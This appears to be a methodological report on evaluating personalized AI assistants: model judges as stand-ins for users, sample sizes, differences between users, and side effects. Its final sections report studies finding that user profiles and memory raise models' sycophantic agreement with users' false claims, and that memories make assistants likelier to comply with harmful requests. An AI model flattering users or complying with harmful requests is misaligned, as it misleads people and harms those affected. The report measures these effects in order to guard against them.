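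In about a fifth of cases, a person disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the same pair. The judge matched that person's answer 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. This is better than predicting the majority's answer, which would never be right in these cases, but only slightly better than guessing at random among three options, which would be right 33% of the time.

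People took about five minutes to explain a choice and just under one minute to make it. Accuracy hardly rose after four examples, so a few explanations are probably a better use of a person's time than more choices. Some people also remain hard to predict however the evaluator sets up the judge. Average accuracy on helpfulness ranged from 39% to 66% between individuals, and was lowest for those who often answered "neutral". The researchers did not have people repeat their judgments later, so nobody knows how close these figures are to the highest possible accuracy.

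### Noticing when a response ignores the user

A judge also has to detect when an assistant fails to use information it should have used. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios with synthetic conversation histories. In one, a user first wants something entirely online but later prefers a mix of online and in-person. Each scenario has one response that uses the history properly and one with a deliberate error. The judge sees one response at a time and classifies it as using the user's information properly, too little or too much.

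Two people and several models judged the same 100 scenarios. The last column shows how often they called a good response faulty.

| Judge | Found too little personalization | Found too much personalization | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

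People were far better than Kimi at noticing too little personalization. Kimi found more cases of too much personalization, but it also raised nearly five times as many false alarms. Newer models may do better. The correct answers were what the scenario writers intended, not real users' opinions.

Across all the scenarios, the models labeled 26.6% of the under-personalized responses as over-personalized. A developer who trusted those labels would make the assistant use the history even less. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, so the models' main difficulty was deciding how that information should affect the response.

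The models picked the good response over its faulty counterpart 89% of the time when they saw the two side by side, but ranked it higher in only 63% of pairs when they scored each response separately. Liu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that a judge can recognize a bad response shown alone. Evaluators should use direct comparisons to decide which of two systems is better, and test separately whether the judge can spot faults in single responses.

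### Validating a judge

Validating a model judge starts with the users' own judgments of responses from the systems under test. The evaluator should draw the comparisons at random from those the judge will handle, because a judge that does well on obvious cases may do badly on the rest. Each person should also repeat some comparisons several days later.

The evaluator then measures the judge's agreement with each person separately and compares it with that person's self-consistency. Suppose the judge matches 72% of both Ana's and Ben's choices. If Ana repeats 82% of her choices and Ben repeats 68%, the formula for the highest possible accuracy gives 90% for Ana and 80% for Ben. The judge therefore achieves 55% of the possible improvement over chance for Ana and 73% for Ben, so its accuracy has more room to improve for Ana. The no-profile and swap tests also apply to judges.

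The evaluator tests for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often its choice changes. Itzhak and colleagues used the judge's confidence ratings to settle such conflicts. Treating conflicting choices as abstentions is safer if nobody has checked those ratings against the users' answers.

Length needs a different test because some users prefer longer replies. The evaluator compares how often the judge and the user pick the longer reply on the same pairs. If Ben picks it 30% of the time and the judge picks it for him 60% of the time, the judge is biased toward longer replies when judging for Ben, even if 60% would be right for Ana. To test whether the judge rewards the mere mention of a fact about the user, the evaluator can add a phrase such as "since you enjoy cooking" to one of two identical replies.

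The judge should be able to abstain, and the evaluator should report how often the judge abstains and how accurate it is on the remaining pairs. People then need to judge a sample of the skipped pairs, because dropping them would limit the results to easy cases.

### Correcting the judge's result

Even a biased judge can be useful if the evaluator measures the bias and subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference:

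corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the human sample − people's rate on the human sample)

Suppose the judge compares personalized and generic replies in 2,000 pairs and prefers the personalized reply in 70% of them. In a separate random sample of 200 pairs, both the users and the judge choose:

| | User prefers personalized | User prefers generic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
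| Judge prefers personalized | 100 | 44 | 144 |
| Judge prefers generic | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

In this sample, the judge preferred the personalized reply 72% of the time and the users did so 58% of the time. The judge therefore overstated the preference by 14 points, and the corrected rate is

70% − (72% − 58%) = 56%

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both sets. The judge and the users disagreed on 60 of the 200 pairs, or 30%, so the 95% margin is

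1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + (0.30 − 0.14²) / 200) = 0.076

The corrected result is 56%, give or take 7.6 points, so users might have no preference. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 70%, give or take 2 points.

In this example, the 200 human choices alone give 58% with a margin of 6.8 points, which is narrower than the corrected margin, so the judge adds nothing. If the judge had agreed with users on 90% of pairs and overstated the preference by 6 points, the corrected margin would be just under 5 points, and the 2,000 extra verdicts would be worth having. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected judge can be more precise than human judgments alone only if it is accurate enough, and that choosing how many human labels to collect for each type of response can narrow the interval further.

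The margins above treat every pair as independent, so they would be too narrow if a few users supplied most of the choices. The evaluator also has to repeat the correction for each comparison between systems. A judge that overrates personalized replies by 14 points may have no such bias when comparing two personalized systems, or may have a larger bias if only one of them often mentions the user's interests.

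### When a substitute is good enough

Model judges are suitable for screening. A developer with 20 versions of an assistant can use a judge to discard those that ignore explicit requests or bring up irrelevant facts, then test the best few with people. The judge may discard a good version by mistake, but that error won't be published as a claim about users. Having people check a sample of the rejected versions would show how often the judge makes this mistake.

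Judges can also rank systems by average preference if the differences are large and the evaluator has checked the ranking against human judgments. Averaging partly cancels out mistakes about different users, as in PRISM-X. When Li and colleagues rescored their responses with a judge from another model family, the scores shifted by about a point out of ten, but the ranking stayed almost the same. The ranking is therefore less likely to reflect one judge's bias, though both judges could share a bias. Small differences still need human judgments, since some of the simulated users in PRISM-X reversed the order of the personal and pooled models.

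Substitutes for people are not yet reliable enough to support claims about individuals. Their individual predictions were poor in the studies by Kirk and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues. Correcting the average doesn't solve this. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer detailed replies and 40 prefer short ones. A judge that predicts "detailed" for everyone identifies the more popular style and is right about 60 people. The evaluator can correct the estimated share who prefer detailed replies from 100% to 60%, but the judge still can't identify any of the 40 users who, like Ben, prefer short ones.

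## Sample sizes, differences between users and unintended effects

Model judges can't yet support claims about individuals, so an evaluator has to collect real choices, and the number needed depends on the claim. It takes dozens of comparisons to show that Ana prefers her personal model, hundreds to show that people in general slightly prefer personal models, and sometimes thousands to show that no group of users is worse off.

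### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose Ana compares a personal model with a pooled one on 20 of her own prompts and picks the personal model's reply 14 times, a win rate of 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the win rate, n is the number of comparisons and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ana's interval runs from 48% to 85%, so she may have no preference.

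To plan a test, the evaluator picks a true win rate worth detecting and a power, the chance that the test will detect it. For 80% power against a 50% win rate,

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Ana needs to make 47 comparisons if her true win rate is 70% and 194 if it is 60%. At 55% she would need 783, which is too many for one person. Each comparison should use a new prompt, because one reply is weak evidence about a model. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer the same prompts five times each. The predicted appeal of a model's replies to the same prompt varied about as much as its average advantage varied across prompts.

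A population can supply 783 comparisons easily, but they are independent only if each comes from a different person. Someone who likes the personal model will tend to keep choosing it, so further choices from that person add less information. With m comparisons per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's choices,

comparisons needed = independent comparisons × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each person makes four comparisons and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so the test needs about 1,250 comparisons from 313 people. With 20 comparisons each, it would need only 188 people but about three times as many comparisons in total. At this correlation, the study needs at least 157 people, however many comparisons each person makes.

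Ignoring this correlation makes results look too precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same correction applies to users, and to prompts that several users share. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI edits to computer code, repeated each task 13 times but planned its sample as if the repeats were independent. The multiplier that accounts for correlation between repeats was between 2.4 and 12.4. The researchers discarded the original power calculation and reported the smallest effects they could have detected, a good practice for any small study.

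### Real differences between users

Very different populations can have the same average win rate of 55%. In this invented example, every user makes 20 comparisons, and those who pick the personal model fewer than 10 times appear worse off with it.

| Population | Truly worse off | Appear worse off | Standard deviation of observed win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's true win rate is 55% | 0% | 25% | 11 points |
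| 80% of users have a true win rate of 65%, and 20% have one of 15% | 20% | 24% | 22 points |

Counting the apparent losers can't tell these populations apart, but the spread of win rates can. The evaluator subtracts the variance expected from chance:

true variance = (observed variance − p(1 − p)/n) × n/(n − 1)

Here p is the average win rate and n is the number of comparisons per user. The result is zero for the first population and 0.04 for the second, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Testing each user separately is less useful, since about five in every 100 users with no preference will show a statistically significant one at the 5% level.

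Differences that are real on the day of the test may not last, so Fradkin and colleagues recommend collecting repeated choices from the same users over a longer period.

Partial pooling uses the spread between users to improve each individual estimate. It moves a user's win rate towards the group average, and moves it further when the user has made few comparisons:

estimate = (n × user's win rate + k × group average) / (n + k), where k = (1 − ρ)/ρ

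With a correlation of 0.2, k is 4, so the group average counts as much as four of the user's own comparisons. If the average is 55%, Ana's estimate falls from 70% to 67.5%. If users differed less, with a correlation of 0.04, k would be 24 and her estimate would be 62%. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) recommends starting from this kind of prior information when comparisons are scarce.

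Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can misrepresent unusual users. Someone with a true win rate of 15% who picks the personal model once in four comparisons gets an estimate of 40% when k is 4. To find the share of users who are worse off, an evaluator should use the fitted distribution of true win rates rather than count the estimates below 50%, because the estimates vary less than the true win rates.

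### Do Arena users rank models differently?

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, argue that overall leaderboards mislead most people. They took the 115 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes and ranked 20 models separately for each user, using both Elo and the Bradley–Terry model. Elo adjusts the ratings of the two models compared after every vote, while Bradley–Terry finds the strengths that make all of a user's votes most probable. The table shows how well the personal rankings matched the overall one.

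| Method | Average rank correlation | Range | Users with a statistically significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 | 42.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 | 9.6% |

Much of the mismatch could be noise. The users wrote 59 different prompts on average, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user, and its win rate with that user has a standard error of about 21 points. Suppose all users had the same tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points. A user's ranking would then correlate with the true one at roughly

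√(15² / (15² + 21²)) = 0.58

For a user with only 25 votes, the figure is about 0.4. This rough calculation ignores ties and differences between opponents, but it shows that an average of 0.43 could arise with little or no disagreement between users.

Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero. A user whose correlation isn't significantly above zero may have cast too few votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry gives lower correlations because it is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is also more sensitive to noise. With so few votes, a model that happens to win all its comparisons can get an extreme strength estimate. Users' Elo rankings from the same votes agree moderately with the overall ranking, so the Bradley–Terry result can't mean that users' preferences are unrelated to that ranking.

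The researchers also predicted users' model ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone. The result is only weak evidence of real differences between users, because the test included just 18 users and the researchers chose their prediction models by how well they performed on those same 18.

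A better test would shuffle the votes among users, keeping the number of votes per user the same, and recalculate each user's correlation with the overall ranking. If the real users matched the overall ranking less closely than the shuffled ones did, their preferences or prompts would differ by more than chance.

### Who loses when the average improves

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example from sleep apnea screening. Adding age and sex to a prediction model cut its overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error fell by 11.3 points for women under 30 but rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and 2.6 points for women over 60. The paper proposes that every group should do better with the personalized model than with the generic one. It also proposes that each group should do better with its own version than with any other group's, which amounts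 to a swap test for groups.

There were only 49 men under 30, so their 2.8 points amount to one or two people. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate how large groups must be before anyone can check that all of them benefit. For a prediction that is either right or wrong,

minimum group size = ln(1 + 4G(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

where G is the number of groups, ε is the smallest benefit that matters and v is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. With four groups, a benefit of 5 points and a 25% chance of error, each group needs at least 645 people. For a benefit of 2 points, it needs about 4,000. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a reliable test, but with smaller groups no test can be reliable in every case.

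Losses within a group can remain hidden no matter how large the group is. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers experiments in which each person tries only one version. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied with the pooled model and 70% of a similar group are satisfied with the personal one. It might be that 10% of people gained and nobody lost, or that 40% gained and 30% lost. Both possibilities fit the results, and adding participants wouldn't show which is true. Having each person compare both versions several times would help.

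A report should therefore give the average win rate, the standard deviation of true win rates, and the estimated share of users below 50%, with an interval for each. That share can be large even when the average is above 50%. If true win rates follow a beta distribution, a common curve for proportions, an average of 55% and a correlation of 0.2 imply that about 41% of users are worse off. This estimate depends on the assumed curve, so the evaluator should try others.

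Evaluators should report results separately for users with unusual preferences, and should identify those users from choices they made before the test. Selecting the users with the worst test results instead would exaggerate their losses, because some of those results are due to chance.

### When Personalization Meets Reality

Dong and Hu, who also tested persona-based judges, examined unusual users, new users and unintended effects together. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting a user's preferences on three datasets:

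| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

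The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate model for each user, and one model that received the user's ID in the prompt. Personalized RM trained on everyone's choices while learning a vector for each user. Another method inferred a hidden description of the user from past choices. A retrieval method put three similar past choices in a language model's prompt. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trained a small network on many users to predict a new user's preferences from a few examples. Most methods used Llama 2 7B.

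Personalized RM was the most accurate method on all three datasets, beating the separate models by up to 6%. The gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% where users disagreed most. On TL;DR, retrieval was close to chance, and the other methods did about equally well. Dong and colleagues attribute the similar results to limited room for personalization, meaning a small gap between a pooled model's accuracy and users' self-consistency. If people are at most 90% consistent, as the researchers suggest, a model that always predicts the majority's choice on TL;DR could improve by only 3 to 9 points.

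The method that performed best on average was not the best for the most unusual simulated user, a PersonalLLM reward model that agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, Personalized RM partly captured them, and a separate model captured them. This supports reporting results for each user, but the evidence comes from only one simulated user.

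For each new simulated user in PersonalLLM, the methods had 30, 100 or 300 choices to learn from. GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on about 100,000 choices per user. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model. Real people's preferences would probably be harder to learn, because people sometimes contradict themselves.

Training on individual users' choices can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. The researchers took a model already trained for both, trained it further on such choices, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies. Its safety and reasoning scores stayed about the same after training on TL;DR but fell by up to 20% with the simulated datasets. Comparing it with a model trained further on pooled choices would show how much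 of this loss comes from personalization and how much from extra training of any kind. The researchers tested reward models, so the loss in a chatbot's own replies could be smaller or larger.

### Checking what else changed

Side effects on other objectives show up in the scores, but a personalized system can also get worse in ways that none of the objectives measure. The simplest check is to ask the same questions with and without the user's profile. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,000 questions, half of which require the user's history and half of which have factual answers that the history shouldn't change. They also had small language models play students who learned facts from larger models. The students' answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher used a personal history.

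Sun and colleagues blame personalization when an answer is right without the history and wrong with it. An evaluator should also count changes in the other direction, because some answers change by chance. Suppose that out of 500 answers, 40 become wrong and 25 become right. The net loss is 15 answers, or 3 points, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √((65/500 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.031

So the true loss could be anything from about zero to 6 points.

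Evaluations should separately test whether a model agrees with the user's mistakes, especially since PRISM-X found that fine-tuning on ratings increased flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each making a doubtful claim suited to a particular invented user. Putting that user's profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Adding a different user's profile instead had little effect, so the increase came from the match between user and message.

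The effect depends on the question and on how the system stores information. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found no significant increase in agreement with wrong answers for eight of nine models on philosophy exam questions and seven of nine on law. Exam questions have little to do with a user's identity, which may explain this result. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems produced up to 40% more sycophancy than giving the model the conversation itself. The memory often kept the user's misconception and dropped the correction.

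A basic set of checks would cover the following:

| Possible change | Test, with and without the profile |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Questions whose answers don't depend on the user |
| Agreement with errors | False claims by the user, mixed with true ones to catch needless disagreement |
| False memories | Questions about things the user never mentioned |
| Taking sides | Personal disputes in which the user is partly at fault |
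| Safety | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound similar |
| General ability | Standard reasoning and coding tests |
| Sources | Whether links work and support the claims |

The tests for false memories and taking sides follow *OP-Bench* (2026). Safety belongs on the list because *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even ordinary memories made assistants more likely to comply with most kinds of harmful request. The check on sources matters because users may reward links without opening them. When Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro information about simulated users' tastes, links accounted for 42% of the predicted gain, and they warn that some of the links may not work.

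### Setting limits

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users give no weight to accuracy, as measured by a model judge. A system optimized only for those users' preferences would not be rewarded for getting facts right. Some limits therefore have to stay outside the weighted sum of objectives, so that higher user approval can't offset a violation.

The evaluator should set each limit before seeing the results and require the whole 95% interval to stay within it. If accuracy may fall by at most 2 points, the 500-question test above fails, because the loss could be as large as 6 points. The usual significance test would have found no clear harm. If personalization truly has no effect on accuracy and 13% of answers change in one direction or the other, as in the example, an 80% chance of passing requires

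(1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.13 / 0.02² ≈ 2,550 questions

An evaluator needs to set a maximum rate of inappropriate agreement as well as limit how much adding a user profile can increase it. Without a profile, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time. A model that starts at 48% could pass a test that only prohibits an increase.

Detecting rare but serious failures requires large tests. If none occur in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a failure rate of about 1% is still possible after 300 replies without a failure. The evaluator should apply the limits at extreme weights and for unusual profiles as well as on average. When a setting breaches a limit, the developer can narrow the range of weights or withhold the profile for that kind of question, then rerun the safety checks and the preference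 test.
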